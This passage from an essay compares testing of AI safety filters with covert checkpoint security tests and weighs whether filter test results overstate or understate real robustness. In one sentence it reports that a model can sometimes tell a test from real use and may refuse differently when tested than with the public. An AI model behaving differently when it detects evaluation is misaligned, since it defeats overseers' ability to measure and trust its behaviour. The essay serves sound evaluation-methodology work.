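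Checkpoints also have a longer history of tests that made the organisation being tested look better than it was. In an article on TSA's covert tests, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that such tests should be independent, unannounced and similar to how motivated adversaries would act, and that an institution has to be willing to hear bad news and act on it.

AI testing meets these standards unevenly. Developers run or commission many of the tests themselves, and the testers are usually paid to try, so their motives differ from those of someone who wants a weapon. Secrecy is easier in one respect, because colleagues can't warn a classifier about a test as they could warn checkpoint staff. But the UK AI Security Institute notes that the main model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so its refusals in a test may not match its behaviour with the public.

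The objections rule out applying the smuggling and checkpoint percentages to AI filters. They are weaker against using those fields to judge whether a filter's test results are likely to be too high or too low. The results probably overstate how well a filter stops determined people, because they have more time than the testers and can go elsewhere. Adaptive tests may understate how well it stops careless people, because an AI attacker, unlike them, doesn't get bored or frightened after the first refusal.
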